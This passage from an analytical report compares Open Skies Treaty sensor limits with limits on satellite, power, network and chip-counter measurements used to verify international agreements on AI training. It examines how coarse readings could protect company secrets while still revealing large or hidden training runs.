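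More evidence may soon come from SatVu's thermal satellites. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June that the company's second satellite was in service, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported in December that SatVu had released the first images from HotSat-3.

### What no overhead image shows

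The Rockdale image shows that heat and power reveal little about a site's purpose. A bitcoin mine has transformers and cooling equipment much like those of an AI data centre, but its computers do different work.

Overhead images do not show which type of chip a data centre uses. Analysts infer it from the owner's purchases and the date the building opened, so an owner who bought chips secretly or replaced old ones could mislead them. A model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are data, so copying them to another country would change nothing visible from above.

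A data centre can train a model and serve its users with the same chips, power supply and cooling. A large training run may use steady power for weeks, while demand from users usually rises and falls over the day. An analyst might therefore get some indication of which is happening from a long record of power use, but not from a single image.

The user of a site may also be unknown. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from others, often under secret terms, and several customers may share one hall. An agreement that limited each developer's computing would need the owner's records or measurements inside the building.

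### Hidden, underground and small sites

Finding a data centre is harder than studying one whose location is known. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports, company announcements and existing databases. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County for cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

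On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Part of the gap exists because the database mostly leaves out smaller sites and those that opened before 2024, rather than because of concealment. China is particularly difficult to cover. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

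A state could build a data centre underground, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* argues that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide. A 100 MW site cooled by air that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would have to move about 8,300 cubic metres of air every second, which would require very large openings. Water carries much more heat by volume, so about 2.4 cubic metres a second would be enough for the same temperature rise.

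A site inside a mountain beside a cold river might need no outdoor fans. It would still release warm water, which a thermal camera might detect, and satellites could photograph the digging and new power lines during construction. A state could also place a data hall inside a steelworks or chemical plant, where cooling towers and a large substation would attract little attention.

Small sites are probably easier to hide. Ten 20 MW sites could hold as many chips as one 200 MW site, and each of the ten might fit in an ordinary industrial building. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Spreading chips across sites makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, but it is less of an obstacle to serving users.

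### Would a limit on overflights protect anything?

If states allowed flights over their data centres under the Open Skies camera resolution limit of 30 centimetres, the limit would protect little, because commercial satellites already take images about as sharp.

The treaty's limit on photographs would mainly hide the number of fans on each chiller. Epoch AI's clearest example is an image of chillers in Abilene with 24 fans each, from Vexcel, an aerial photography company. Since anyone can buy such images of American sites, the limit would matter mainly in countries that restrict aerial photography. Even there, it might stop mattering once Vantor launches its planned higher-resolution satellites. The radar limit would hide even less, since commercial satellites have taken sharper radar images than it allows for years.

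The angled cameras on aircraft could photograph some things that satellites often miss, such as the walls of halls like Amazon's, whose cooling systems are hard to analyse from directly above. The owner of such a hall might gain more from a limit on the camera's angle than from a limit on its resolution.

Thermal imaging is the main area in which Open Skies aircraft would reveal more than satellites. At SatVu's resolution of 3.5 metres, even a large cooling tower fan is less than two pixels wide. At the Open Skies infrared limit of 50 centimetres, the same fan would be 11 pixels wide, and an analyst could probably tell which cooling units were working. If 10 of a site's 40 chillers were warm on one flight and 30 on the next, in similar weather, the site would probably have become much busier. To keep aircraft from revealing more than satellites do, the thermal limit would have to be about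 3.5 metres.

Even that would not hide the pattern of use over time. A thermal camera so coarse that it recorded a whole site as one pixel might still show when a large training run began and ended, if it took a reading every hour for months. To hide this, an owner would need a limit on how often the camera could record. The yearly flight quotas under Open Skies had this effect, but they do not apply to satellites.

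## Could measurements inside a data centre be limited in the same way?

A meter inside a data centre could record how the site's activity changes from hour to hour, and limiting the sharpness of aerial images would not hide this. With fine enough readings, inspectors could also tell whether the chips were training a model or serving users, and might learn how the model is built. States that wanted to check how a site is used without exposing the model would have to limit the detail of the measurements in space, time or value. The Open Skies Treaty limits detail in space, to 30 centimetres.

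*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of device that inspectors could add to existing data centres: physical sensors, such as power meters, and network taps, which intercept the data that chips send each other. Many of the technologies it proposes do not exist yet, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 used small numbers of chips or simulations.

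### Four ways to make a reading coarser

Suppose a meter shows that a site is drawing 87.34 megawatts (MW) at 14:03:07. An agreement could adjust four features of the data inspectors receive.

| Feature | Example of a limit | What it hides | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time interval | One average per hour | Changes within the hour | Total energy |
| Rounding | Nearest 5 MW, here 85 MW | Small changes | Large changes |
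| Aggregation | One total for the whole site | Which racks were busy | Combined activity |
| Delay before release | 30 days | What the site is doing now | Everything, a month later |

Delaying inspectors' access to the readings resembles the Open Skies ban on sending images to the ground during a flight. It works well for information that is only sensitive for a short time, such as the date when a company starts training its next model. But it also delays the discovery of a violation, and a forbidden training run might be over before the inspectors see the first reading.

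### How much computing a month's energy allows

A site's total energy use for a month is probably the coarsest useful measurement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using energy data to estimate how many operations a site has carried out, but warns that coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

A 100 MW site running at full power for 30 days uses 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The chips use only about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If they run at half their peak speed on average, the site performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, or about 8 × 10²⁵ in the month.

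Newer chips do much more computation with the same energy. Nvidia publishes peak figures for a 100 MW site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. These figures depend on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. All the rows below assume the chips run at half their peak speed.

| Chip and number format | Operations per joule of site energy | Operations in 30 days |
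|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 3 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, 8 bits | 3.5 × 10¹² | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, 4 bits | 7 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The same meter reading can therefore correspond to amounts of computing that differ more than 20-fold. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. A month of computing at the Rubin site would have exceeded that threshold in any of the three formats, but a month at the H100 site would not have reached it.

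Even inspectors who know which chip is in use cannot convert joules into an exact number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia's older A100 chip. Changing the number format altered this energy by a factor of 13.5. It also varied by a factor of almost two with the values being processed, because some values make more transistors switch.

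An operator could use this variation to hide work. In the experiments, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If an operator declares 100 such operations, inspectors have to accept a reading of up to 219 picojoules, because the declared work could have used that much. If the operations used only 110 picojoules, the operator has 109 left for undeclared work. An 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so that is enough for more than 200 of them, provided the chip has time to run them.

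Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. They calculated that the share could not exceed 1.16 and demonstrated 0.41 in a run that used no more energy than one with no hidden work. To lower the ceiling to 0.059, inspectors would have to re-run the declared work on their own chips and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can yet reliably read from outside. They would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two calculations the researchers had measured.

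If these shares also held for the Rubin site at 16 bits, inspectors who knew only the energy total and the declared format could miss 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, well above the former American threshold. Under the strictest conditions, they could miss at most 2.4 × 10²⁵. But the measurements come from single A100s, and an operator with thousands of chips has more ways to divide up the work.

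A monthly energy total also cannot distinguish training from serving users. A site that trains a model for two weeks and then serves users for two weeks can use as much energy as one that serves users all month. The total can support a rule on the size of a site or its overall computing, but a rule on training needs other evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one source of such evidence, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

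### Site power from second to second

Finer power readings can show whether a data centre is training a model or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips serving users handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use usually has no steady rhythm.

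In a second study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how fine the readings must be. They simulated a data centre's power use and wrote a program that searches five-minute records for a rhythm, even one that drifts. The table shows how often the program detected training that the operator was not trying to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on records without a large training run.

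| Readings per second | Averaging time of each reading | Training recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | None | Nearly always |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

Negotiators could use this table much as the table of interpretation levels is used for aerial photographs. An agreement that restricted training would need at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If an agreement limited only total energy, the meter could average over a full minute, which would reduce a swing that repeats every one or two seconds to at most about 1 per cent of its size.

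Readings taken several times a second would also show when a training run started, paused and ended, and how long each step took. Step length depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step, the chips and how they are connected. A competitor could not work out any of these from the timing alone, but one who already knew most of them could estimate the rest.

The simulation's training rhythm comes from published measurements, but the researchers had to construct their own pattern for serving users, which weakens the simulation as evidence. Some other work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can have a rhythm similar to that of training and cause false alarms. Batteries that smooth a site's demand to help the grid could also remove the rhythm, so the meter would have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

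### Racks

Meters on every rack could show whether racks declared idle are idle, and how many racks are working on the same job. Nvidia's Rubin racks hold 72 chips each, so the 100 MW site has about 556 racks, each accounting for about 0.18 MW of the site's power. The readings would also reveal how the operator had divided a training run among its machines. Where several companies rent racks in one hall, they would show how busy each company's racks were.

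Adding together the power readings of many racks hides small jobs better than large ones. Suppose the power of each of 100 racks swings by 10 kilowatts. If the racks are training one model in step, the total swings by 1,000 kilowatts. If they are doing unrelated work, the swings partly cancel, and the total typically varies by only about 100 kilowatts, because the sum of unrelated swings grows with the square root of their number. Reporting one total for every 100 racks could therefore obscure the work of individual customers while leaving a large training run visible.

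### Network traffic

A network tap can give inspectors much stronger evidence than a power meter. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the data that chips exchange against the work the operator has declared. But this traffic can include parts of the model and of users' requests, so the tap would have to analyse it on site and release only the result. Baker and colleagues also expect the most capable taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

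Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on the traffic itself especially promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the site. That connection could carry text to users but would be too slow for the chips to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and switches, but not the model or its code.

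The difference in traffic is large. If the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, they send 400 kilobytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters jointly with other groups of chips, they might have to send a two-byte correction for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes, at each step. Over a connection limited to 400 kilobytes a second, one step would take almost six days. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the parties would have to review such a limit regularly.

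A simple count of bytes reveals less than the traffic's contents, but it can still help reveal a model's size. If power readings show one training step a second and the network count shows 720 terabytes an hour, the network carries 200 gigabytes per step. Anyone who knows that each correction takes two bytes can then calculate that the model has about 100 billion parameters. This calculation needs both readings, so limits set separately for each meter could fail in the same way as separate limits on cameras and infrared scanners.

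### Records from individual chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current, measuring it ten million times a second, while the chip ran 17 openly available language models and 25 other tasks. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

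Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference to accuracy. An agreement could therefore set a much lower sampling rate and still let inspectors recognise training. The experiment does not show how much better that lower rate would protect the model's design.

Rahman and Tajdari used far fewer readings. Once a second, they read nine of the counters built into Nvidia's chips, which measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 test runs on nine types of chip, their program identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When the researchers disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43 and 87 per cent.

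In the site simulation, one power reading a second missed two-thirds of the training records. On a single chip, measuring nine quantities at the same rate was enough, partly because the chip's signal is not mixed with those of thousands of other chips. A limit on the time between readings therefore means little unless the agreement also specifies what the meters record and where. The operator's software reads the built-in counters and could falsify the results. Inspectors could own and seal an external probe, but they could rely on the counters only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering.

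Rahman and Tajdari call the counters privacy-preserving because they do not read the model, its training data or its settings. An analyst may still be able to infer some of this information. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used variations in a chip's power and temperature to infer details of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. These included its layers and its attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text. Power and temperature are among the nine counters, although readings once a second may be too slow to reveal such details.

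Other performance counters can reveal information about users' text. Some language models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a chip's performance counters to measure how much work each expert received. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. The counters used in *MoEcho* are not among the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used. An agreement could therefore list the permitted counters and ban all others, as the Open Skies Treaty does with sensors.

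### Why a limit on each reading is not enough

If a meter adds a random error of about 5 MW to each hourly reading of a site's power, an analyst can learn little about a change of 1 MW from a single reading. But random errors partly cancel when the analyst averages many readings, and the error of the average is 5 MW divided by the square root of the number of readings. It falls to 0.5 MW with 100 readings, and to 0.19 MW, about the power of one Rubin rack, with the 720 readings of a 30-day month.

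Rounding has the same weakness. If a site's power varies by several megawatts around an average of 87 MW, readings rounded to the nearest 5 MW will mostly be 85 or 90, and their average will still be close to 87.

Taking readings less often may not help either, if each one is a snapshot. If a training cycle lasts 1.1 seconds and a meter takes one snapshot a second, each snapshot catches the cycle at a slightly different point, and after 11 of them an analyst has seen the whole cycle. Combining several aerial images taken from slightly different positions works on the same principle. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two snapshots a second were enough to detect rhythms nominally too fast for that rate. A meter should therefore average over the whole interval between readings.

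Weak evidence also accumulates over many records. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who disguised the training rhythm so well that the program missed it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute records. For each record, they calculated p, the probability that a record without a large training run would look at least as suspicious, and converted it into a score of 1/(2√p). They then multiplied the scores together over a whole day, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A record with p = 0.01 scores 5, so five such records in a row are enough to raise the alarm, while an ordinary record usually scores less than 1 and lowers the product. After a day, the method had caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

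Inspectors can make do with coarser data if they watch for longer, but so can a spy with access to the same data. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a site's power use precisely if inspectors may ask whether it is above any level they choose. On a 100 MW site, seven questions are enough to find it to within 1 MW, because each answer halves the remaining range. An agreement therefore has to limit the total amount of information released, as flight quotas did under Open Skies.

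Differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members, can be used to track how much measurements reveal. A program adds random noise to each figure before release. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much the figure can reveal about one protected item, such as the activity of a single rack. Whether the rack is running or idle can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1, so a single figure is almost useless for guessing what the rack is doing.

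Under the composition rule, the ε values of successive releases add up. Thirty daily figures with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 3, which raises the factor to about 20. The parties could agree on a yearly total and stop releasing data when they reached it. Releases from every meter that registered the rack's activity would have to count towards the same total.

In the standard method, the typical size of the noise is the largest effect the protected item can have, divided by ε, so a smaller ε requires more noise. For a rack that uses up to 0.18 MW and an ε of 0.1, the noise is about 1.8 MW. This hides the rack but not a training run that adds 50 MW. To keep the total ε for 30 daily figures down to 1, the noise in each figure would have to be about 5.4 MW. Differential privacy can therefore protect small customers at a site where inspectors are looking for large training runs, but it cannot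 hide a large run from inspectors who need to detect it.

### What would replace the calibration target?

A load bank, a large electrical heater with precisely controllable power, could do for a power meter what the black and white bars do for a camera. Engineers would raise and lower its power at regular intervals, so that high and low power took the place of white and black. A meter that averages over one minute should record 64 per cent of the size of a smooth swing that repeats every two minutes, the same share of contrast that a camera keeps for bars one pixel wide. It should not detect a swing that repeats every minute.

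Testing a meter with swings of only one speed would not be enough, because 21 per cent of a faster swing, one that repeats every 40 seconds, would remain in the readings. If a meter recorded more detail than the parties had agreed, they could lengthen its averaging time, much as the Open Skies parties set a higher minimum altitude for a sharper camera.

A load bank can test what the meter records, but testing whether inspectors can recognise training in the readings requires known computing jobs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it did what its operator had declared, such as answering requests or standing idle. A program learned from these recordings and then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds,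 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The test used a small model on a single chip, and the method depends on the quality of its recordings. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recordings, the program could later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run known training jobs to check the alarm. Inspectors would need a series of test jobs, from easy to hard to recognise, much as a calibration target has bars of decreasing width. A faulty monitor may catch an obvious training job and still miss one that closely resembles the declared work.

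The recordings also have to cover several days. In a smaller check, when the recordings came from a few minutes of one day, the program flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

The operator would also want to test whether the meter reveals too much. The parties could build two models that use about the same amount of computing but have different numbers of layers, and run one of them, chosen at random, in each trial. Analysts from the other side would see only the data the agreement permits and try to identify which model had run. If they were right in about 50 of 100 trials, they would be doing no better than guessing. Each trial should include as much data as inspectors would collect in a real monitoring period, because repeated readings can reveal more than a single one.

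These tests protect the operator only if the meter applies the limits before any data leaves the site. It would have to average and round the readings and add noise inside a sealed case, then erase the original readings, as Open Skies teams erase raw camera data. Both sides would need to examine the hardware and software, because the operator might fear a hidden transmitter and the inspectors false readings.

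Baker and colleagues call for devices that both sides have vetted, but they list suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and mutually secured computing clusters among the problems engineers still have to solve. Certification would also have to be more frequent than it was for cameras, because a chip's power pattern depends on the chip and the work it is doing, while a camera's resolution does not depend on what is on the ground. An operator that installed new chips or began a new kind of work would need new recordings and new tests.

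## Would limited measurements make monitoring acceptable to secretive states?

The limits on Open Skies sensors probably made observation flights easier for the Soviet Union to accept, but they do not explain why it agreed. Its delegation offered a 30-centimetre resolution limit for cameras in May 1990, but the talks stayed deadlocked for more than a year afterwards. The Soviet government also wanted other things from the treaty, and it became flexible only after a failed coup.

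### Why the Soviet Union agreed

The sensor limits do not seem to have been decisive in the Soviet Union's choice to open its territory. Its delegation stopped insisting on closed areas by November 1991, and the delegations were still arguing about sensors and resolution at Christmas. If the limits had been decisive, the Soviet side would have wanted them settled first. It could, however, assume that some limit would follow, since even NATO had asked for cameras no sharper than 15 centimetres.

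The taxi option, which let the host supply the aircraft, is a better explanation for Soviet acceptance because it addressed the Soviet military's fear of hidden sensors. Dunay and colleagues call it decisive. But they also report that the American and Soviet foreign ministers struck a bargain on it in October 1990, and that nearly a year of deadlock followed. Their source for the bargain is a later talk by the head of the German delegation, who was in a good position to know what the ministers had agreed but less able to know what had persuaded Soviet generals.

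Soviet strategists also cared a great deal about flying over the United States, which no other agreement would have let them do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors could visit only a few American sites. According to Dunay and colleagues, opening the United States and Canada to flights balanced opening the Soviet Far East. Yet when the parties first shared out their flights, Russia and Belarus asked for only four over the United States, out of 26. The right to fly there may have mattered more as a sign that the two powers were equals than as a way to get pictures.

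NATO had also begun to accept equal access to the images in 1990. By the summer of 1991, the Soviet Union could expect to get most of what it wanted on data, aircraft and camera resolution, but it still had not agreed to a treaty.

That summer Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, proposed restarting the talks. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that Moscow found easier to accept than NATO. The two sides were still far apart when the coup failed in August. Its leaders included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, so the institutions most attached to secrecy presumably lost influence. In early September the Soviet delegation came to Vienna without new instructions, but it was so sure of receiving them that the informal discussions dealt almost entirely with possible Soviet compromises.

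The resolution limits could not have hidden the 57,000 pieces of equipment that the Soviet army had moved out of inspectors' reach in 1990, its most recent attempt at concealment. A photograph at 30-centimetre resolution clearly shows a depot full of tanks, so opening Siberia to flights exposed them. Moscow had less to lose from this by late 1991, because in June it had promised to report how many pieces there were and where, but it still accepted flights that could check the report.

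The camera limits were therefore closer to a condition of the treaty than its cause. Soviet officials had said that sharper cameras would begin to harm national security, and a treaty that gave sharper pictures to about 25 governments would have been much harder to defend in Moscow. But as long as the Soviet leadership did not want openness, the limits did not change its mind.

### Ratification in Moscow

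The agreed limits did not end the opposition in Russia's armed forces either. Officers remembered American spy flights and feared more of them. President Boris Yeltsin submitted the treaty to parliament on 13 September 1994, but Russia ratified it only in the spring of 2001 (Dunay and colleagues give both 18 April and 26 May as the date) and deposited the ratification document that November.

Much of the delay came from a deadlock between Yeltsin and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, and from Washington's greater interest in Russia ratifying a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. These causes had little to do with sensors, so the long wait is only weak evidence that the limits failed to reassure the military.

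An analytical note prepared for the Duma gives a better idea of what Russian officials weighed. It focused mainly on the information Russia would gain and the cost. It estimated that the flights would add 6 to 7 per cent to the total volume of information Russia collected, counting only one band of mostly visible light. This would partly make up for the West's superiority in intelligence, and Russia could reduce its costs by leasing observation aircraft to other countries.

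A government deciding whether to accept AI monitoring would probably weigh what it would learn about others against the secrets it might lose and the freedom it would give up. Limiting the detail of measurements reduces the loss of secrets, but the limits apply to everyone, so the government also learns less about others.

### Two neighbours without a limit

Hungary and Romania signed an agreement on 11 May 1991, ten months before the Open Skies Treaty, that allows observation flights with no resolution limit and no minimum altitude. Negotiators wrote the main text in three days in February and the annexes in two and a half days in March. Each country may make four flights a year over the other, of up to three hours or 1,200 kilometres. The observing side decides whose aircraft to use, so the host has no "taxi option", the right to insist that its own aircraft be used.

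Hungary and Romania had a history of strained relations, and Hungary was concerned about the large Hungarian minority in Romania. Both governments wanted to show that they would settle such problems by negotiation, and to show the West that they could cooperate.

On 29 June 1991, a Romanian aircraft made a demonstration flight over Hungary and Romania. In fair weather over Hungary, it flew at 1,500 metres and took photographs with a resolution of 10 to 15 centimetres. Over Romania it was raining and the cloud was as low as 400 metres, so the crew descended to between 200 and 250 metres. The photographs taken there had a resolution of 2 to 3 centimetres, which was enough to show the dimensions and components of a vehicle. This was at least ten times finer than the Open Skies Treaty later allowed. By the end of 1998, the two countries had made more than 30 flights, each of which cost Hungary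 about 5,000 euros.

Hungary and Romania could allow such sharp pictures partly because they had few technical secrets from each other. As former Warsaw Pact members, they used much of the same Soviet-designed equipment. Hungarian inspectors checked the Romanian aircraft in under three hours because their air force had flown the type for decades.

The images taken under the Hungarian-Romanian agreement also went to only two governments. The agreement forbids either side to use them against the other's security and apparently to pass them to third states, though the published English text is garbled at that point. Under the Open Skies Treaty, every party can ask for copies. A resolution limit matters more when many governments will see the images than when the only recipient is trusted not to share them. The United States and China have advanced AI secrets and little trust in each other, so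 the Hungarian-Romanian solution would hardly suit them.

### Five conditions for AI

A limit on measurements would remove a state's main reason for refusing AI monitoring if five things were true:

1. Coarse readings show the activity that the agreement restricts.
2. Only finer readings show the secrets that the state wants to protect.
3. The monitored state can test for itself how much the readings reveal.
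4. Nobody can later recover the detail that the limit removes.
5. The state fears losing secrets more than being caught in a violation.

The rule determines whether coarse readings can show the restricted activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to verify AI agreements, describes rules based on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Satellite images and energy totals can help identify sites large enough to matter, but they cannot show whether such a site is training a model. Limits on AI research would be even harder to check, because some experiments need few chips.

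Negotiators can choose rules that coarse measurements are enough to check. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces limited the number of tanks and artillery pieces, which inspectors could count, but did not limit the quality of armies. Such rules may miss the most dangerous activity. A limit on the size of data centres, for example, would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model in a small one.

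### Evidence and secrets in the same signal

A limit on image resolution can let inspectors recognise a tank without revealing the calibre of its gun, because the tank is much larger than the bore. In a data centre, the measurements inspectors need can also reveal what a state wants to keep secret. Inspectors need about two power readings a second to recognise the repeating pattern of a large training run, and those readings also show how long each training step takes, which is a clue to the model's design.

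A sealed device could analyse the readings on site and report only whether it found AI training. The monitored state and the inspectors would then have to worry about whether they can trust the device, instead of about the readings. Such a device is harder to check than a camera, but the state knows in advance everything the device is supposed to send.

Even the coarsest measurements reveal some secrets. Outsiders disagree widely about China's data-centre capacity, and a government may value that uncertainty. A single yearly energy figure from each site would remove much of it. If an agreement restricts total computing, limiting the detail of measurements cannot help a state keep that total secret. The Soviet Union faced this problem with its tanks beyond the Urals.

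### How much can a reading carry?

Inspectors looking at the same negative can agree on what a camera recorded, but tests of whether power readings reveal a model's design are less conclusive. If analysts are asked to tell two models apart, the result depends on their skill, and the other side may not send its best analysts. It may also find better methods later and apply them to old readings.

Limiting the amount of data released gives firmer protection. Suppose a meter at a 100-megawatt (MW) site releases one figure an hour, rounded to the nearest megawatt. Each figure is one of 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. A year of hourly figures carries at most about 7 kilobytes. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so analysts cannot reconstruct it from those figures, however good they become.

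The ceiling protects a model's weights much better than it protects small secrets, such as the model's basic design. The number of layers in a model fits into a single byte, and a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 39 hourly figures. An ordinary power meter has no access to such a key, but a meter that someone had tampered with might send one out bit by bit in figures that looked normal, so the state would still have to inspect the meter.

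The monitored state must also consider what others already know. Estimates of the computing at Huawei's Horinger site are uncertain partly because outsiders don't know how much power the chips use. Even a coarse meter reading would make those estimates more precise when combined with satellite images and estimates of chip sales. Before agreeing to monitoring, the state can work out how much a reading would reveal in combination with such information, much as the US government calculated which sites a proposed flight would expose. But it cannot account for sources it doesn't know about, such as an informer inside the company.

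Secretive states may also worry that inspectors will demand finer readings once the meters are in place. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification mechanisms for harmful purposes. Open Skies offers some reassurance, because every party had a veto over sharper sensors and the limits agreed in 1992 still apply.

### Is secrecy the real objection?

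A state that plans to break an agreement will object to monitoring at any level of detail, and it can give protecting secrets as a respectable reason. In 1990, the Soviet delegation moved its limit on camera resolution from metres to 30 centimetres within two months. Soviet security needs cannot have changed that much so quickly, so the earlier figure was probably a bargaining position.

Offering a limit is useful even then, because it tests whether the stated reason is the real one. If a government can help design the meter, choose the test models and watch the results, and it still refuses, other governments may reasonably suspect, though without proof, that it has something else to hide. A government may also intend to comply but want to remain free to change its mind, which no limit on detail would address.

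A state might give up this freedom in return for confidence that its rivals have done the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause. Readings from Chinese data centres could ease that concern, but only if they were detailed enough to show a violation. If negotiators make the readings too coarse in order to protect secrets, they weaken the reason for accepting monitoring.

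### A prohibited run that the meter misses

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations but does not limit how much data centres serve models to users. A company has a 100 MW site with 40,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. To protect the company's models, the parties let inspectors see only the whole site's average power draw for each hour.

The company declares that all its chips are serving users, but uses some of them to train a forbidden model for 30 days. The number format affects how many chips it needs. In the table, the chips are assumed to run at half their peak speed.

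| Number format | Share of the site needed | Chips | Power | Time needed with the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 50% | 20,000 | 50 MW | 15 days |
| 8 bits | 11% | 4,400 | 11 MW | 3.3 days |
| 4 bits | 6% | 2,200 | 6 MW | 1.7 days |

With 8-bit numbers, the secret run needs 11 MW. If user demand moves the site's power between 70 and 100 MW over the day, a steady 11 MW does not stand out. The training chips would also draw roughly the power that inspectors expect from chips serving users. Their power would swing by several megawatts about once a second, but an hourly average would hide these swings.

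The limit prevents a competitor who obtained the readings from working out the length of a training step or the size of the model, as the company wants. But it also prevents the inspectors from seeing that the company is training a model at all. The two-metre cameras that the Soviet delegation first offered would have failed in a similar way, because they would have hidden the guns but also made the tanks barely recognisable.

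Finer readings might reveal the training run. They revealed most disguised runs in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, but it is unclear how well they would work when only a ninth of the site is used for training. They would also reveal the length of each training step.

Slow connections between groups of 128 chips, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, would expose less. The secret run would need about 35 such groups to exchange large amounts of data, which the slow connections would prevent. The power readings could stay as coarse as before. However, the company could not use the site for large training runs that the agreement permits. Even so, negotiators who find that a coarse reading misses a violation should look for something else to measure before asking for a finer reading.

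### Company secrets and ageing limits

The governments that negotiated the limits in 1992 owned most of the military equipment the limits protected, so a defence ministry could weigh revealing a secret about its own tanks against learning about other countries' tanks. With AI, governments would get most of the benefit of monitoring, while companies would bear much of the risk.

A company may fear domestic competitors as much as foreign states, and the customers who rent its chips have their own secrets to protect. The company could lobby or go to court against meters that its government had accepted. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether verification is technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that may well decide whether a state agrees.

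Companies would have more reason to cooperate if they could help design the tests and run them on their own models. American defence contractors, who could not refuse an overflight, had less influence under Open Skies.

AI also changes much faster than tanks. A tank keeps the same gun for decades, so a camera limit that hid the calibre in 1992 still hides it. Leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. The Open Skies parties spent more than seven years adapting their rules to digital cameras. If an AI agreement capped a site's energy use and the parties took seven years to revise the cap, at that rate the same energy would by then power about ten times as much computing (1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5).

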